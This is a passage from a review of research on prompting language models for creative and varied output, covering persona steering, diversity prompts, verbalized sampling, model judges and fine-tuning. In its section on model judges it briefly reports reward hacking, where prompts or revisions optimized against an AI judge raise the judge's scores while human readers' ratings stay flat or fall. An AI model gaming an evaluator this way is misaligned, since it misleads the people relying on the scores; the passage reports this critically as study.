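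Pai and colleagues also looked at why prompting for two roles might fail. They prompted Llama to be both a creative professional and an environmentalist, and measured how far its activations moved along each role's arrow. The activations moved towards the creative professional but away from the environmentalist, which suggests that one role can crowd out another in a single prompt. With BILLY they moved towards both, as expected, since the method adds those arrows.

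In one example, the task was to redesign a hospital. The environmentalist arrow alone produced community gardens, and the creative professional alone produced a "Bioluminous Biome". Together they produced "Fractal Forests" of short-lived gardens inside glass domes. This idea combines the two roles, but much of its novelty is in the wording. A judge that rates originality and elaboration could easily reward such wording, and nobody rated whether the ideas would work.

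It's also unclear whether BILLY needs several roles. Every combination that included the creative professional scored very well. Going from the creative professional's arrow alone to three arrows raised the scores further, but going from four to seven did not. An arrow that separates "creative" answers from neutral ones may act largely as an instruction to be unusual, like the word "eccentric" in "eccentric poet". Comparing the creative professional alone with a mixture of the environmentalist and other roles not known for creativity would show how much the mixture contributes.

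## Prompts for a varied pool of ideas

Varied personas are one way to make a model's ideas differ from each other. A company that wants a new product has a practical reason to care about variety, because it will launch only the best idea and drop the rest. Fifty versions of a desk lamp are little better than one, while fifty unrelated products give the company many chances to find something good. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, compared 35 prompts to see which gave GPT-4's ideas the most variety. (The first two later ran the tests of threats and tips on academic questions.)

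### One product, 35 prompts

Every prompt asked for ideas for physical products for American college students that could sell for less than about $50. The base prompt requested 100 ideas of 40 to 80 words each and allowed ideas that were not clearly feasible. Other prompts added a role, an extract from an article on brainstorming, a tip, a threat or a working method. The researchers ran most prompts in ten separate conversations, which produced 1,000 ideas per prompt. For comparison, they used ideas by MBA students at the Wharton School.

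The score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of ideas in a pool, so a low score means a varied pool.

| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| (Students' ideas) | 0.243 |
| Work in steps: list titles, revise them, then describe | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Plea from a user who will lose their job if the ideas are too similar | 0.370 |
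| Tip of $200 | 0.374 |
| Threat to turn the model off | 0.375 |
| Base prompt | 0.377 |
| "Most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| Extract from a *Harvard Business Review* article | 0.387 |
| Five good earlier ideas | 0.403 |
| Entrepreneur | 0.406 |
| Five good earlier ideas and how similar they are | 0.432 |

Only the step-by-step prompt made the ideas much more varied. Offering GPT-4 a tip or threatening it made practically no difference. Asking it to play the most boring person alive produced a more varied pool than asking it to play an ordinary entrepreneur. Showing it good examples made its ideas more alike, probably because it imitated the examples.

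Small changes in wording mattered as much as the choice of strategy. The creative entrepreneur prompt scored 0.354 when it included a demand for novel ideas. Adding a sentence about the importance of "diverse and bold" ideas raised the score to 0.393, meaning the pool was less diverse. Meincke and colleagues calculate that differences of about 0.01 are statistically significant. But each prompt had only ten conversations, and ideas within a conversation depend on each other, so much of the ranking might change in a second run.

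The comparison favours the students in two ways. Their pool combines the work of many individuals, while GPT-4 wrote each pool of 100 ideas in a single conversation. GPT-4 also writes every description in the same pattern, which raises the similarity score even when the products differ. For example, a heated mug and a desk lamp with a study timer scored 0.36, almost as high as the average pair under the base prompt. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and the students may therefore be due to writing style.

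### Why working in steps helped

The best prompt told GPT-4 to list 100 short titles, then revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more different, before writing any descriptions. Meincke and colleagues credit breaking the work into small tasks. Under the base prompt, the model finishes each idea before starting the next and never revises earlier ones. The step-by-step prompt has it revise after the whole list is written, so it can replace one of two similar titles.

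The demand for difference can't explain the gain by itself. Several other prompts insisted that no two ideas be the same, and the best of them reached only 0.354. The revision step probably did more, though the experiment didn't test it separately. It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from the prompt at all, because the older version of GPT-4 couldn't handle such a long task and the researchers switched to a newer one for this prompt alone. (Whether reasoning in steps makes any single idea more original is a separate question.)

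### How quickly the ideas ran out

A longer test compared the base prompt and the step-by-step prompt on the same newer version of GPT-4. In each conversation, the model generated about 1,200 ideas in batches of 30, with all the earlier ideas still in its context. The researchers measured how similar each new idea was to the closest earlier one. The step-by-step prompt produced less similar ideas for about the first 750, with the biggest advantage between 100 and 500. After about 750 ideas, the two prompts were equally repetitive.

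An idea counted as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier idea was 0.8 or more. By that rule, 13.8% of the ideas from the base prompt and 11.7% of those from the step-by-step prompt were repeats. To estimate how many different ideas each prompt could ever produce, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count fish: catch some, mark them, throw them back, and see how often marked fish turn up again. If a prompt can produce $T$ ideas, all equally likely, then $N$ draws give on average

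$$U = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

different ones. For the step-by-step prompt, $N$ is about 1,200 and $U$ about 1,060, which gives a $T$ of about 4,700. The estimate for the base prompt is about 3,700.

These totals are extrapolations, since GPT-4 never wrote that many ideas. The formula ignores that some ideas are far more likely than others, which probably makes the totals too low. But the 0.8 rule is lenient, which inflates them. For example, a gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion scored 0.74 and so count as two ideas. The researchers also left out about 15% of the step-by-step runs, in which GPT-4 wrote that its list was bold enough and skipped the revision. Leaving them out makes the prompt look more effective than it is. Only the similarity scores compare GPT-4 with people, because there are no human figures for repeats or exhaustion.

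### Combining pools

Pools of ideas from different prompts overlapped little. This may be because a conversation tends to start with the ideas its prompt makes most likely, and different prompts make different ideas most likely. In a sample of 1,200 ideas, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times, often near the start of a list.

Suppose $k$ pools of equal size each have an average similarity of $s_w$ within the pool, and ideas from different pools have an average similarity of $s_b$. The combined pool then has a similarity of about

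$$s = \frac{s_w}{k} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)s_b.$$

If, for illustration, the average similarity between ideas were 0.38 within pools and 0.26 between them, it would be 0.32 for two pools combined and 0.28 for five. The average for the students' pool is lower for the same reason, since most of its pairs contain ideas from two different people.

Meincke and colleagues recommend combining pools because they overlap little, but they didn't measure a combined pool. Their "hybrid brainstorming" condition, in which GPT-4 merged and improved ideas from 40 conversations, scored only 0.393. However, all 40 conversations used the same prompt, so they probably started from much the same ideas.

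Selecting ideas for their differences can produce a more varied pool than any of the prompts. A program that started from one random idea and kept adding whichever idea raised the similarity least built a pool with a similarity score of 0.144, well below the students'. But neither the program nor the rest of the study accounted for the quality of the ideas. A bad idea can still add variety, such as the researchers' example of a pill that makes students healthy, good-looking and smart.

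### Why models repeat themselves

Pretraining a language model produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly. Alignment training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions of it, at two sizes.

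They asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while Meta's own aligned version answered 7 most of the time. The base models' most common answer was also 7, so alignment seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. In a game of hide and seek, the opponent knew the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. The larger base model won 75.5% of the rounds and Meta's aligned version won 31.0%.

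They also held poetry contests on four topics, with people comparing poems in pairs. On every topic, people judged the base model's poem the most original and an aligned model's the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated slightly with pleasantness (0.34) and not with originality (−0.08). Aligned models may be less original because developers use people's preferences to align them, though three models and four topics are a small sample.

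Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turned this into a formal argument. They assume that the reward in training is the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for being typical, which they measure by the base model's own probability for the answer. With $q$ for the quality, $b$ for that probability and $\alpha$ for the strength of the bonus, the reward is

$$q + \alpha \log b.$$

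Training also includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. Under both, the model does best to give each answer a probability $p$ such that

$$p \;\propto\; b^{\gamma}\, e^{q/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. If $\gamma$ is 2, alignment has the same effect on these answers as halving the temperature, which raised the probability of "doorstop" from 0.70 to 0.91 in the earlier brick example.

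Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. People tended to rate the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful. This supports the typicality bonus, but clear writing is also more probable than muddled writing, so some of the preference may be for clarity.

Training on preferences also can't explain all of the sameness. Zhang and colleagues measured the pool diversity of poems at each stage of training for one 70-billion-parameter model. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on people's preferences, so more than two thirds of the loss came before preference training. The chat format may contribute too. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the hidden markers separating the user's words from the assistant's narrow the range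 of answers, even at high temperature.

### Different models, similar answers

Asking models from several companies may not give a user much variety, because their answers tend to be alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real users. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from every model and discuss 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models compared it to a river in most of their answers.

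Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to how similarity is measured. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score high even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas score above 0.8. Pairs of the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected do so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. But nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well write about rivers too.

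Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time question on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The rest contained many rarer comparisons, including a glacier, a pickpocket and a calligrapher, but most of the rarest appeared only when a model offered several metaphors in one answer. The river appeared in 85.1% of the answers with a single metaphor. The models can evidently produce other metaphors, but they rarely do when they give only one.

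### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, makes use of this. The user asks for several answers at once and has the model state a probability for each. Adapted to the brick, their prompt would be:

> Give five possible answers to the request below. For each one, write the text and a numeric probability. Pick them at random from the tails of the distribution, so that every probability is under 0.10. Request: suggest a creative use for a brick.

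Aligned models concentrate on the most likely answer to a request, so a request for a joke gets one very familiar joke. If the user asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most likely answer is a mix of common and rare jokes. In one test, five plain requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke about a fork in the road, while asking for jokes with probabilities produced five different ones. Users can also get more diverse answers by lowering the maximum probability allowed for each answer.

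Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows averages over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality out of 100.

| Task | Measure | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Diversity (%) | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
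| Poems | Quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | Diversity (%) | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Quality | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | Diversity (%) | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Quality | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

The method roughly doubled diversity for poems and jokes, but a plain request for five answers achieved most of that gain, and the probabilities account for only about 15% to 40% of it. Quality fell noticeably for stories, most of all for the weaker models. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 43.8 to 37.8, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing. A version that also told the model to think step by step did better on poems, with an average diversity of 25.8 and quality of 64.7.

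Human raters saw more benefit from the probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they gave pairs of stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so most of the increase came from asking for a list. Each score is based on only 30 pairs from a single model, and the raters judged how different the texts were, not how good they were.

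*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did not help on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the correct ones covered 92.8% of them, and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%. The two methods did about equally well with a small Llama model.

The stated probabilities carry some information. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a US state, single requests kept returning California and Texas, but the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A model that can describe a spread of answers doesn't necessarily draw from it, though, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states. *Sample What You Say* (2026) adds that restoring diversity is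 not the same as following a particular distribution. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants unusual ideas, but it does matter to someone who wants to use a model's answers in place of a survey.

### Evidence from newer models

The repetition has lasted into 2026. *PRISM* (2026), published in October, describes aligned models as returning to a few familiar answers, and the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested still favoured the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that changing the prompt reliably made those models' answers more diverse, as measured by embeddings. This is the best sign that the Wharton study's general finding holds for newer models.

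The rankings of particular prompts are less certain, because a prompt's lead on one model may shrink on the next, as with the ordinary and famous personas. The order of the 35 Wharton prompts comes from two versions of GPT-4 released in 2023. The 2026 ICML abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* repeats the original gain in creative writing, 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same company, which suggests that the method should work well on the models of 2026, but this is a prediction. Outsiders can't easily repeat West and Potts's comparison on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

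## Jokes, poems and stories judged by people

Most of the experiments so far asked for ideas, and a model or a distance formula usually scored them. Readers are the obvious judges of writing meant to be funny or moving. In 2025 Morain and Ventura, in *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?*, asked members of the public to judge jokes, poems and very short stories produced with four prompting methods. Readers rated all four about the same, but when they ranked the texts side by side, those from prompts that a computer had optimized over 100 rounds came last.

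### Four ways to ask for a joke

The texts were jokes and poems under 500 characters, stories of exactly six words, and "flash fiction" stories under 1,000 characters. The table shows the joke prompts for each method.

| Method | Prompt for a joke | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Write a joke that is completely new and original, with a length limit | GPT-4o |
| Hand-written | The model plays a "Pulitzer-winning author" of classic jokes about modern life with an ironic twist | GPT-4o |
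| OPRO | "Craft a joke so unique and hilarious it transforms the comedy landscape!", then further demands for wit and surprise | GPT-4o |
| R1 | The basic prompt | R1 |

R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Morain and Ventura count this as a form of prompting, but R1 is also a different model from GPT-4o, so any difference between the first and last rows could come from the reasoning or from the change of model.

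OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. They developed it at Google DeepMind mainly for tasks with a right answer, and it works in a loop:

1. A model receives the 20 best prompts so far, each with its score, in order from worst to best. It also sees a few sample questions.
2. It writes eight new prompts that are meant to score higher.
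3. Another model (or the same one) answers a set of training questions with each new prompt, and a program counts the correct answers.
4. The new prompts join the list with their scores, the weakest drop out, and the loop starts again.

On a set of primary school maths problems, the search began with "Let's solve the problem", which got 60.5% of the training questions right. By the sixth round it had found "Let's do the math!", which got 78.2%. Its best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on new questions, against 71.8% for the widely used "Let's think step by step". The search is useful because small changes in wording matter so much. With the same model, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%.

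A program can't score poems by counting correct answers, so Morain and Ventura replaced the third step with a model judge. GPT-4o wrote five texts from each new prompt and rated each text for quality, novelty and creativity. The prompt's score was the average of these ratings, with texts that were too long or already online scoring zero. The loop ran for 100 rounds on each kind of text. The winning prompt for flash fiction prescribes a plot in which a raindrop carries the memories of people who have walked in the rain, evidently because that idea had scored well in earlier rounds.

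### What readers thought of them

For each method and each kind of text, the researchers generated ten texts and kept the one that GPT-4o rated highest. They did this ten times, which gave 160 texts. They recruited participants through social media and received 189 responses. Each participant saw 16 texts, one for every combination of method and kind. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about each text's quality, novelty and creativity, such as "This joke is funny". Then they ranked the four texts of each kind. First place earned four points and last place one, so a method with no advantage would average 2.5.

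| Method | Readers' rating | Readers' ranking score | GPT-4o's rating minus readers' | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 3.33 | 2.52 | 0.53 | 3.86 |
| Basic | 3.28 | 2.74 | 0.19 | 3.47 |
| OPRO | 3.27 | 2.15 | 0.76 | 4.03 |
| R1 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 0.84 | 4.08 |

The last column is the sum of the readers' rating and the gap.

The readers' ratings differed significantly only between the hand-written prompts and R1, by 0.09 points. The kind of text made about three times as much difference, with flash fiction averaging 3.41 and jokes 3.13. In the rankings, OPRO did significantly worse than each of the other three methods. However, comparing all four methods with one another takes six tests, and after the usual correction for multiple tests, only the gap between OPRO and the basic prompts would remain significant.

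OPRO's texts tied on ratings but lost on rankings. A reader who sees one poem at a time can give nearly every competent poem a 3 or a 4. Ranking makes readers choose between poems, so a slight dislike shows up clearly if many of them share it.

### How a prompt can please the judge and nobody else

GPT-4o and the readers ranked the methods differently. GPT-4o rated R1 0.61 points above the basic prompts and OPRO 0.56 points above them, so a researcher who saw only the last column would probably recommend both. The readers rated R1 0.04 points below the basic prompts and OPRO 0.01 points below them.

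The reason is easy to see if one splits the judge's score for a prompt $i$ into two parts,

$$J_i = H_i + B_i,$$

where $H_i$ is what readers would say and $B_i$ is the judge's error. A loop that keeps the prompts with the highest $J$ will collect prompts with a high $H$, a high $B$ or both. If the two parts vary independently and follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_B$, then a prompt that leads the average by $g$ on the judge's scale leads on the readers' scale by an expected

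$$g\,\frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

Across the four methods, the standard deviation is about 0.03 for the readers' ratings and about 0.25 for the judge's errors. Based on those figures, less than 2% of a method's lead in the judge's scores would reflect a real difference in the readers' ratings. Four methods are far too few for a precise estimate, but the judge's errors clearly vary much more than the readers' ratings do.

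Yang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, with prompts that often scored 5% to 20% higher on the training questions than on new ones. They argue that this does limited harm if every prompt's score is inflated by a similar amount, because the best prompt on the training questions is then still the best elsewhere. With GPT-4o as judge, the inflation varied widely, from 0.19 for the basic prompts to 0.84 for R1. The 0.19 is an average of errors in both directions, since GPT-4o underrated the novelty of the jokes, poems and flash fiction from the basic prompts by about a point.

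*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes the same effect without a search for prompts. A model repeatedly revised essays in response to a model judge, and the judge's scores rose while human annotators' scores fell.

The six-word story that GPT-4o rated highest was "Moonlight kissed gravestone; memories whispered softly." The joke it rated highest, written by R1, is a string of puns about a router in couples therapy. Morain and Ventura say that these texts rely on familiar tropes from their genres, and that they look competent at first but then feel generic.

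### Do other model judges do better?

GPT-4o was only one judge with one set of instructions, and a better judge might not make these errors. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested another judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers collected 100 stories by members of a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama and 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

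| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | 0.01 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.31 |

The last column covers only the human stories. It would be 1 if Llama and the readers put every pair of stories in the same order, and 0 if their orders were unrelated. Readers saw little difference in creativity between the two sets. Llama gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so no prompt could have raised the score. Its creativity ratings were most closely related to the amount of detail in a story and unrelated to how surprising it rated the story.

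The low agreement is partly due to noise in the human ratings. Each story had only about 2.2 of them, so even a perfect judge would not have matched their averages closely. That noise can't explain why Llama 3.3 gave every AI story full marks. But Llama 3.3 is older than most of the models it judged, and Tutone and colleagues tested no other judge.

The evidence in favour of model judges mostly comes from studies that asked narrower questions or chose their judges better. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had a model check stories for specific features, such as genre, tone and completeness. The model agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings were close to those of two human annotators, while GPT-4o's matched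 them less well and in one case ran in the opposite direction. A 2026 survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, describes a small model trained on readers' book reviews that matched human ratings better than GPT-4o. A model judge can therefore be good enough, but someone has to check it against people on the same kind of text.

This weakens the evidence from studies that measured gains from prompting with a model judge alone. A judge can rate everything half a point too high without distorting a comparison between prompts, as long as the error is the same for every prompt. In Morain and Ventura's data, the error differed by 0.65 points between methods, more than the 0.38 points that separated evolved personas from a plain request on a scale of the same length. The persona comparison used a different judge and task, so the gain may well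 be real, but a model judge's ratings alone can't establish it. Studies that also used human judges, such as the one on group discussions among copies of GPT-3.5, provide stronger evidence.

Newer work has the same problem. Wong and colleagues added short factual snippets to AUT prompts, and snippets about randomly chosen things raised judged novelty from 69.0 to 85.4 out of 100. One model, given a snippet about a small harpsichord called a virginal, suggested plucking its strings with a fork. The four models that wrote the answers also rated them, and Wong and colleagues say the next step should be to add human judges. They also cite Morain and Ventura as having shown that a prompt's structure affects creative quality, which is nearly the opposite of what the survey found.

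### How far the null result reaches

The survey has limits, but it was large enough to detect a difference of 0.09 points, so it would have detected a half-point increase in readers' ratings from any of the methods.

Only GPT-4o and R1 wrote texts, and both are well behind the models of late 2026. The texts were very short, and a better prompt may not improve a six-word story much. Each method had just one prompt for each kind of text. Two computer scientists wrote the four "hand-written prompts", and they acknowledge that an expert could probably write better ones. The readers were members of the public with no particular training in judging literature.

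The selection step may have hidden differences between the four methods. Readers saw only the text that GPT-4o picked as the best of every ten. If GPT-4o tended to pick the same style whatever the prompt, the methods would have looked more alike than they were. Showing only the best texts would also have hidden the weakness of any method that produced many bad texts along with a few good ones. The result therefore applies to a prompt followed by a GPT-4o filter, and a user who takes the first answer might notice larger differences.

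Morain and Ventura also measured pool diversity by mean cosine distance, separately for each kind of text. Averaged over the four kinds, R1 had the most varied texts (0.571), followed by the basic prompts (0.493), the hand-written ones (0.447) and OPRO (0.376). The averages fit their conclusion that longer prompts narrow the range of answers, but the six-word stories from the hand-written prompt were more varied than those from the basic one (0.433 against 0.392). The six-word stories from OPRO were by far the least varied (0.185), and the prompt for them specified love, loss or transformation as the theme. What a prompt specifies probably affects variety more than its length does. The measure can also miss similarities between texts. The flash fiction from OPRO scored 0.607, barely below the basic prompt's 0.632, although its prompt gave every story the same raindrop.

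### Turning up the temperature

The word "knob" in Morain and Ventura's title is a response to an earlier paper about a different control, temperature, which users and researchers often call the creativity setting of a language model. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested this idea by giving Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2.

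Thirty-six people each read five of 31 stories. They rated how novel and how typical each story was compared with a reference, the story the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. They also rated how well each story's parts held together and how hard it was to follow.

On a five-point scale, novelty rose by an estimated 0.31 points per unit of temperature, or about 0.6 points over the whole temperature range. Stories also became harder to follow, by 0.24 points per unit. Temperature had no significant effect on the other two ratings. A separate analysis of 100 stories at each temperature found that stories generated at higher temperatures were not much further from the reference in meaning. A small sample was more likely to include an unusual story at higher temperatures, but unusual stories also appeared at lower ones.

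This is expected, since temperature never changes which words the model ranks as most likely. But the study was small, with one old model and one prompt, and the software limited each step to the 50 most likely tokens. Without that limit, high temperatures would probably have produced more novelty and a lot more nonsense.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on chosen texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on a literary task.

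They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing (MFA) programmes. The writers and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content. This prompt is much richer than any in Morain and Ventura's survey.

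For the other condition, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They cut each author's complete works into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to turn each description back into the original passage. They left the passages that the writers had to emulate out of the training data.

Readers compared one human and one AI passage at a time without knowing which was which. The 28 writers judged each other's work but never their own, and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same pairs. The paper reports odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. If a reader picks the AI passage with probability $p$, the ratio is

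$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2,$$

so a ratio of 0.13 means that $p$ is about 27%. The table converts all the ratios in this way.

| Readers | Judged on | AI passage preferred, prompted | AI passage preferred, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers | Match with the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Match with the author's style | 51% | 80% |

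The MFA writers clearly preferred human prose to prompted AI prose, but moderately preferred fine-tuned AI prose to human prose. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), puts the experts' preference for human prose over prompted AI prose at 82.7%, well above the 73% that the odds ratio implies. The two papers may combine the readers' votes differently, but in both the preference reverses with fine-tuning.

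General readers preferred the quality of the AI prose even when the models were only prompted, but they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the MFA writers. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, general readers tended to explain their choices by flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery. Morain and Ventura surveyed general readers, so trained writers might have ranked the four methods quite differently.

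The change seems to come partly from losing typical AI phrasing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more confidently it flagged a prompted passage, the less the MFA writers liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer played a measurable part. A prompt with twenty excerpts can include an instruction to avoid the model's usual phrases, but training on an author's complete works makes the model less likely to produce them in the first place.

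The two conditions don't match perfectly, because the prompted passages came from three models and 50 authors, and the fine-tuned ones from GPT-4o and 30 authors, with one AI passage per author. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might do better with the same prompt. The task was imitation, and readers judged quality and likeness to an existing style but not originality, so a fine-tuned model could win by mimicking well. Testing whether training improves creativity more than prompting does would require open-ended stories from both prompted and fine-tuned models, with trained readers rating originality and quality separately.

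## How much of the score comes from the prompt

To measure how much of a creativity score comes from the prompt and how much from the model, an experimenter has to vary both and repeat every combination many times. Jennifer Haase and six colleagues did this in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. In December 2025 they asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request 10 ways, and ran each of the 120 combinations 100 times.

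An automatic scorer from the OCSAI family rated the originality of about 567,000 ideas from 1 to 5. A list's originality was the average rating of its ideas, and its fluency was the number of valid ideas. Nobody rated usefulness. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all at their default settings.

### Splitting a score into its sources

The researchers treat each list's score as a sum:

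$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

Here $Y_{mpr}$ is the score of the list that model $m$ wrote for prompt $p$ on run $r$. The other terms are:

- $\mu$, the average score of all the lists;
- $\alpha_m$, how far the model scores above or below that average across all prompts;
- $\beta_p$, how far the prompt scores above or below it across all models;
- $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$, the interaction, which is the extra amount that this model gains or loses with this prompt;
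- $\varepsilon_{mpr}$, the sampling variation, which is the gap between this list and the average list for the same model and prompt.

Every term except $\mu$ has a variance, and the four variances add up to the total. The prompt's share is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}}.$$

The table lists the shares. Its third column uses the published averages to convert the originality shares into standard deviations on the five-point scale.

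| Source | Share of originality | Typical size in points | Share of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 0.18 | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 0.17 | 4.22% |
| Interaction | 12.07% | 0.10 | 10.83% |
| Sampling variation | 10.56% | 0.09 | 33.70% |

The choice of prompt affected originality almost as much as the choice of model did. It also affected fluency, the number of ideas a model writes. Giving the model the role of the most creative person on the planet cut the average list from 57.6 ideas to 20.5, and all twelve models wrote fewer ideas. The researchers conclude that prompts have little impact on fluency, but this contradicts their own averages.

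The prompt's share of the variance is small because the other sources of variance are much larger. Mistral Nemo, a small model, wrote about 11 ideas per list, while GPT 5.1 wrote about 153. Under the plain prompt, the length of GPT 5.1's lists also varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 132 ideas. A source's share is relative to the other sources in the same experiment, so a prompt can shorten lists by almost two thirds and still account for a small share.

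### Which prompts worked

| Prompt | Originality | Ideas per list |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.49 | 57.6 |
| One example (storing yarn in the bottle) | 3.48 | 49.5 |
| List of domains to think across, such as art and survival | 3.88 | 55.4 |
| Warning against generic ideas | 3.81 | 24.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about the bottle's features | 3.46 | 61.3 |
| Role of the most creative person on the planet | 3.89 | 20.5 |
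| Reworded request | 3.63 | 62.5 |
| Ban on titles and colons | 3.51 | 46.3 |
| Same information in a different order | 3.59 | 55.0 |
| Spelling errors | 3.48 | 55.6 |

Three prompts raised originality by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The role and the warning also shortened the lists of ideas, which could raise the average simply because the model leaves out its more ordinary ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since the prompt that listed domains did as well as the role with almost no loss of ideas. But that prompt also told the model to be bold and weird, the sort of cue that Carichon and colleagues suspected was behind the gains from formal creativity methods.

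The example, the spelling errors and the instruction to reason step by step made almost no difference. Built-in reasoning helped a little. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B scored 0.12 points higher than the ordinary version across the ten prompts, but wrote 38% fewer ideas.

The researchers treat the reworded and reordered prompts as minor variations, equivalent to the plain request. But the reworded prompt raised the scores of all twelve models, by 0.14 points on average. It also changed more than the phrasing, because it asked for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas that go beyond typical uses", which the plain request did not.

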